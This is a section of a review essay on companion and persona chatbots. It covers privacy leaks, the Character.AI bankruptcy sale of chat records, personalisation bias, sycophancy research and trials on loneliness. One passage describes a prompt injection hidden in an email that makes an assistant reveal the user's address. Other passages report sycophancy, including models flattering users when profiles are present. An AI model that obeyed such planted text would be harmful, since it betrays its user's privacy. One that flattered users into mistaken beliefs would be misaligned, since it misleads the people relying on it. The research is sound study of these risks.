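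These results also raise the question of whether training a model to play a villain makes it malicious in ordinary conversation. Zhao and colleagues found that a copy of Llama trained as Freddy Krueger refused far fewer harmful requests, but they didn't test for this wider change. If the persona selection model is right, a prompt that clearly labels the training dialogue as a performance should limit the spread. Without the label, the model might learn that its assistant is a character who talks like Freddy Krueger. Researchers could test this by training two copies on the same lines, one with the label and one without, then asking both for advice about money with no persona in the prompt.

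## Privacy, flattery and dependence among users

A character can harm its user without saying anything offensive. Someone who confides in a companion chatbot every evening leaves a long private record with the company that runs it. The chatbot may also agree with them when a friend would object, or take up time they used to spend with friends. The 2024 surveys warn about leaks and isolation but offer little evidence from users.

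### How personal details escape

When the profile of Daniel, the nurse on night shifts, is in the model's context, the model can use any part of it in any reply. If he asks for a letter to his landlord about a broken lock, the model might mention that he is out every night from nine, revealing to a near-stranger when the flat is empty. An attacker can make such leaks worse. If the assistant reads Daniel's email, the text of each message enters the same context, so a sender can hide an instruction for the model to include Daniel's address in the reply.

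A memory store adds the risk of retrieving another person's records. Retrieval selects passages that resemble the question, regardless of who wrote them. If a company keeps all users' chats in one store and doesn't restrict each search to the user's own chats, one user's question about insomnia may bring up another user's confession.

Training on conversations makes personal details harder to remove. Carlini and colleagues (2021), in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, generated a lot of text with GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, and used the model's probabilities to pick out passages it had probably memorised. They recovered hundreds of word-for-word passages, including names, phone numbers and email addresses, some of which appeared in only one training document. A company can delete a stored chat when a user asks, but that doesn't change a model already trained on it.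 Training a separate small module for each user avoids part of this problem, because the company can delete one user's module without affecting anyone else's.

A model may also infer things that users never mention. Staab and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Memorization*, had models guess attributes such as location, income and sex from people's Reddit posts, and the first guess was right up to 85% of the time. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, gave 38 American students a chatbot for two weeks and had two models infer each student's politics from their messages, which averaged 90 per student. The students rated GPT 4.1 Mini's understanding of their politics as somewhat accurate in 71% of cases and Claude Sonnet 4's in 45%.

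Seventeen of the 38 students had described themselves as liberal or very liberal, so a model that guessed "liberal" every time might also have satisfied about 45% of them. Only the result for GPT 4.1 Mini is therefore good evidence of inference. Unlike a profile that Daniel can read and correct, a guess that the model makes afresh from his old messages isn't written down anywhere.

### Character.AI's chats in the bankruptcy court

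Chat records can also change hands when a company fails. Character.AI's owner filed for bankruptcy in Delaware in October 2026, when it was losing $8 million to $9 million a month, according to CNA's *Character.ai to sell app and ongoing business for $24.7 million cash*. It then put the platform and its users' chat histories up for auction.

The attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia objected. According to Infobae's *Character.AI será vendida en una subasta por quiebra* (2026), their filing lists more than 21 million American accounts, including over 2.1 million registered with an age below 18. Users had told characters posing as therapists and physicians about self-harm, eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, the Oregon Attorney General's *AG on AI selling user conversations* (2026) reports. Character.AI links each chat to a profile and an IP address, and had given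 risk scores to users it flagged.

The first bidder, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, was formed the day before Character.AI selected it. Hong (2026), in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*, found in the court filings that the company offered $10 million and that the proposed contract neither required it to keep existing privacy protections nor limited what it could do with the data. Character.AI had told users in its policy that "we do not sell personal information for monetary consideration", according to IBTimes UK's *Bankrupt Character.AI Plans to Auction Off Children's Chats About Suicide and Self-Harm*.

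The same bidder won the auction with an offer worth over $32 million, including $24.7 million in cash. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company says the buyer will not receive the accounts or data of users under 18. It also denies that it is selling data to a data buyer, saying that the chats move with the platform so that adults can keep their characters and histories. November headlines about the sale of children's chats therefore don't match the terms the company announced on 2 December.

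The exclusion may still miss some children's conversations. A 13-year-old who claimed to be 20 has an adult account, and someone who confided in a character at 16 may be 19 by now. The sale also includes the company's AI models. Futurism's *Did Google Test an Experimental AI on Kids, With Tragic Results?* reports that Character.AI has used conversations to train its models. Leaving out the accounts would not remove anything the models had memorised from those conversations.

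On 3 December, the states and a consumer data watchdog asked the judge to postpone the 7 and 8 December hearing by a week (Geoghegan, 2026, *State AGs Seek Delay Of Character.AI's Ch. 11 Sale Hearing*). The sale still needed the judge's approval.

### Worse answers for some users

A model may serve some people less well when it is told who they are. Vijjini, Basu Roy Chowdhury and Chaturvedi (2024), in *Exploring Safety-Utility Trade-Offs in Personalized Language Models*, call this personalisation bias. They gave models the user's identity and measured utility and safety. Utility was performance on general knowledge, mathematics, programming and reasoning, and safety was how harmless the replies to unsafe requests were. Both varied significantly with the user's identity, in open models such as Llama and Mistral and in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o.

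This resembles Gupta and colleagues' finding that GPT-3.5 did worse at chemistry when it played a religious person, but here the religious person is the user. A weaker answer is harder to justify in this case, because the user wants help with a chemistry problem and hasn't asked the model to imitate anyone.

Some of the variation may have little to do with prejudice. In *Principled Personas*, telling a model that its name was Gustavo lowered its accuracy on some tasks. To test for prejudice, researchers can include harmless details about the user, such as a favourite colour, and check whether a religion or a disability changes the answers more than the colour does.

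Users can't easily discover this bias because each sees only the answers they receive, but a company can detect it by sending the same questions under many profiles. Vijjini and colleagues also discuss remedies, including instructions in the prompt and further training on preferred answers. Developers have since replaced all the models tested in the study, so the size of the effect today is unknown.

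### Agreeable characters

A character designed to be kind may tell users that they are right when they aren't. Shah and colleagues tested whether agreeable characters are more sycophantic, using 13 small open models and 275 personas that ranged from confrontational critics to accommodating mediators. They measured agreeableness by having each model rate every character on 40 questionnaire statements about trust, altruism, cooperation and sympathy. The model then played the character and responded to 4,950 messages in which a user gave an opinion and asked for agreement. A program scored each reply by its key words and phrases, giving 1 for agreeing, 0.5 for partly agreeing and 0 for disagreeing.

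In nine of the models, the more agreeable characters agreed with the user significantly more often. The table shows some of the results, with the first column of figures giving the correlation between a character's agreeableness and its average agreement with users.

| Model | Correlation | Agreement with no persona | Average agreement with a persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.87 | 0.36 | 0.05 |
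| OLMo 3 7B | 0.85 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 0.01 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 3 1B | −0.20 | 0.37 | 0.59 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | −0.48 | 0.39 | 0.40 |

In those same nine models, playing a character reduced agreement on average. For Llama, 99.3% of the characters scored clearly below the default assistant, so even the most accommodating mediators mostly agreed with users less than it did. The default assistant tends to describe itself as agreeable, which may partly explain the difference. The gentler of two characters will probably flatter more, but this study provides no evidence that removing the character would reduce flattery.

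The paper's introduction reports an effect of 2.33 standard deviations for the model SmolLM3, but the results give 0.46 for SmolLM3 and at most 1.28 for any model. The smaller figures are safer to quote.

Shah and colleagues also propose a score for how far a character departs from the plain model:

gap = (*S*_p − *S*_base)(1 + *A*_p)

Here *S*_p is the character's rate of agreement, *S*_base is the plain model's rate and *A*_p is the character's agreeableness, from 0 to 1. Clearly negative scores count as truthful and clearly positive ones as deceptive. The formula works badly when a character lowers the rate of agreement. If two characters both lower it from 0.4 to 0.2, one with an agreeableness of 0.9 scores −0.38 and one with an agreeableness of 0.1 scores −0.22. The more agreeable character therefore appears more truthful, even though both agree equally often.

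A broader problem is that the messages express opinions, and agreeing with an opinion isn't necessarily inaccurate. A character who contradicted everybody would get a perfect score. The results show which characters agree more often, but not whether they agree when they shouldn't.

### Profiles that encourage flattery

Researchers at Meta measure flattery by counting only inappropriate agreement. For *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) wrote 3,298 messages designed to draw flattery, each tailored to one of 953 invented people. They labelled every claim in advance, for example as false, disputed or impossible to check. A model judge then recorded a failure only when the reply did not challenge a claim that called for correction. On 99 examples set aside for checking, the judge matched human experts 92.9% of the time.

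Across 14 models, putting the matching person's profile directly before the message raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points. A past conversation with an invented person also raised it, even when that person was unrelated to the message. A long analytical text lowered it slightly, so the length of the context doesn't explain the increase. Models seem to become more deferential when the context contains somebody's personal details, even if the details are irrelevant.

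Suppose Daniel's profile says he prides himself on never missing a training run. If he writes that three weeks of shin pain must mean his legs are toughening up, the assistant should tell him to rest or get it checked. But the model could use the profile to write a more welcome reply about his dedication.

Jain and colleagues found larger effects with real people's conversations, although their test measured something different. They had five models respond to requests for personal advice, with and without the students' conversation histories, and a model judge checked whether each reply pointed out any wrongdoing by the person asking. Adding a short memory profile, which many assistants create from past chats, increased sycophancy by 45% in Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% in Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% in GPT 4.1 Mini. The profile made no significant difference to Llama 4 Scout, but the full conversations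 made that model 25% more sycophantic. Llama 4 Scout and Gemini also became more agreeable after invented conversations that contained nothing about the user.

GPT 5.1's level of flattery did not change significantly with either the profile or the conversations. This is only one model, but the result suggests that an assistant can have information about its user without flattering them more.

Jain and colleagues also asked students to rate how far a model's political explanations reflected their own views. The ratings rose, by roughly 0.25 to 0.5 points on a four-point scale, only when the model had correctly inferred the student's politics. Such inferences can therefore limit the views people hear as well as invade their privacy.

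Neither study's rate shows how often people meet flattery in daily use. The 38 participants in one were all college students in the United States, and in the other, Meta's team wrote its messages to provoke flattery. Meta's researchers had little reason to exaggerate, though. According to Jain and colleagues, the company's assistant tailors its replies with data from Facebook and Instagram, so a finding that user profiles cause flattery is awkward for Meta.

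Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that human raters had only a weak preference for replies that agreed with them in three public collections of ratings. Developers often attribute sycophancy to this preference. In one collection, raters chose the more validating reply 35.5% of the time and the less validating one 24.9% of the time, and the rest were ties. The gap was smaller in the other two (8.6 and 1.5 points), and much of it came from cases where agreement was appropriate.

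Their detailed figures are less reassuring. For mistaken claims about morals or relationships, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, where ordinary users vote for the reply they like. In Community Alignment, which collects judgements from people in five countries to study differences in values, raters slightly preferred the less validating reply. The result apparently depends heavily on who the raters are and what they think their job is. A companion service that learns from its own users' votes would be closer to Chatbot Arena.

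Model judges can also introduce the problem. The Meta team trained a small Llama model with judges instructed to reward supportiveness, empathy and similar values. Its rate of inappropriate agreement was 2.95 points higher than when the judges were instructed to play those values down. The team deliberately chose values likely to have this effect, so the result shows a possible cause, not necessarily a typical one. The result is still a reason for caution in training companions, since empathy is one of the first qualities a developer would want to reward.

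### How much people use companions

Jiangjie Chen and colleagues warn that people who treat a character as human may rely on it too much and withdraw from other people. How serious this could be depends partly on how much time people spend with their characters, and most available figures on that come from organisations with an interest in the results.

Infobae reports that the states' filing puts Character.AI at about 12 million monthly users, who spend an average of 120 minutes a day on it. The states want to show the court how much private material is at risk, and a company selling itself has reasons to report high engagement. The average also may not reflect typical use, because a few people who chat all day could raise it a lot. The source cited in the January 2026 survey gives 25 million monthly users, which may be just as accurate because it predates the ban on teenagers and the bankruptcy.

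A survey of Americans by the Pew Research Center, which doesn't sell chatbots, gives a different impression of teenagers. According to a summary in Business Standard, 57% of teenagers had used AI to look for information, 54% for homework and 47% for fun, while 12%, or about one in eight, had used it for emotional support or advice. The survey covers AI in general, so it doesn't describe the people who choose a companion service, and some teenagers may not want to admit that they confide in a machine.

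### Trials of loneliness and dependence

The best controlled evidence comes from a four-week trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). Researchers randomly assigned 981 people to use ChatGPT by text, with a neutral voice or with a more expressive one, and to talk about personal matters, impersonal matters or anything they liked. Questionnaires measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use, such as use that gets out of control.

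The assigned conditions had modest and mixed effects. Voice at first seemed better than text at limiting loneliness and dependence, but this advantage shrank among heavy users, especially with the neutral voice. Personal conversations left people slightly lonelier than open-ended ones but tended to make them less dependent. Among heavy users, impersonal conversations were associated with more dependence.

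The clearest pattern was that people who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier, more dependent and less sociable, whatever their assigned condition. However, the researchers randomised the type of conversation but let participants choose how long to chat, so heavy use may have made people lonely, or lonely people may have chatted more. Everyone in the trial also used the chatbot, so there is no comparison group to show how people would have fared without one.

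The participants spent an average of about five minutes a day with ChatGPT. The figure in the states' filing is more than 20 times as high and is for characters that users choose or invent themselves. The trial is therefore weak evidence about what happens to someone who spends two hours every evening with one character.

Other experiments have found benefits. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, De Freitas and colleagues (2024) report that talking to a companion chatbot relieved loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching YouTube videos. In a further study that lasted a week, the companion reduced loneliness throughout.

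These results don't contradict the trial. A conversation can make someone feel better that evening and still replace a phone call to a friend that would have done them more good over the year. To test this, researchers would have to follow people for months and randomise the amount of use, for example by paying some heavy users to cut their use by half. Withdrawing a companion could distress users, so the study would need safeguards.

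### What teenagers did with their characters

A study presented at the CHI conference in 2026 examined what young people want from characters before judging whether they should have them. Its researchers write in Business Standard that they spent July 2024 to March 2025 in Character.AI's official Discord community. They analysed 2,236 posts by users aged 13 to 17, 59% of whom had created their own characters.

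The teenagers used characters for comfort, for creative work and for trying out identities. One had a favourite "comfort bot" for when she had her period, based on Percy Jackson, the hero of a children's book series. Another wrote a three-book saga by talking with characters. Some modelled characters on difficult people in their lives, such as an annoying sister or a toxic friend, and rehearsed or rewrote what had happened between them. Others made copies of themselves with superpowers.

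The researchers found tricksters and angst-ridden "dark souls" as well as soothing companions, and many of these characters were not flatterers. They argue that treating all companion AI as one thing hides these differences. The sycophancy results partly support this argument, since a character's personality changed how often it agreed with the user in most of the models Shah and colleagues tested.

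The study is good evidence of how these teenagers used the service but weak evidence of how it affected them. The researchers relied on what teenagers wrote about their creativity and comfort and did not track their wellbeing. People who post in a product's official community tend to like the product, and someone whose life had gone badly wrong might well have stopped posting.

Families have described far worse outcomes in court. Sewell Setzer III was 14 when he died by suicide in February 2024, after becoming deeply attached to Character.AI's chatbots. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company and Google that October. According to IBTimes UK, the two companies agreed in January 2026 to settle lawsuits by families who said the chatbots had harmed their children. A settlement doesn't establish whether the chatbot caused the harm, and lawsuits can't show how common such harm is.

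A trial of ordinary size could easily miss a rare catastrophe caused by prolonged use. If the rate were one in 10,000 users, a hypothetical figure, we would expect about 0.1 cases in a trial with 981 participants but 1,200 in a service with 12 million users. Modest average effects in a trial are therefore very weak evidence about rare catastrophes. Researchers could study these better by investigating individual cases closely, with access to the conversations.

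### Bans and laws

Character.AI stopped offering open-ended chat to users under 18 in November 2025. Giella reports in *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* that the company called this and its other steps "more conservative than our peers". The CHI study accepts that the ban is meant to protect teenagers but objects that it also ended the creative uses observed in the study. It favours redesigning the characters instead.

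China regulates the service itself through rules on human-like AI interaction, which took effect on 15 July 2026. As that date approached, the South China Morning Post reported that ByteDance and Alibaba would disable custom agents with human-like characters. In the United States, chatbot safety laws in California, Colorado, New York and Connecticut take effect on 1 January 2027, according to the Oregon Attorney General. If the judge approves the sale of Character.AI, the company expects the sale to close around 31 December, so the new owner would have to comply with these laws almost immediately.
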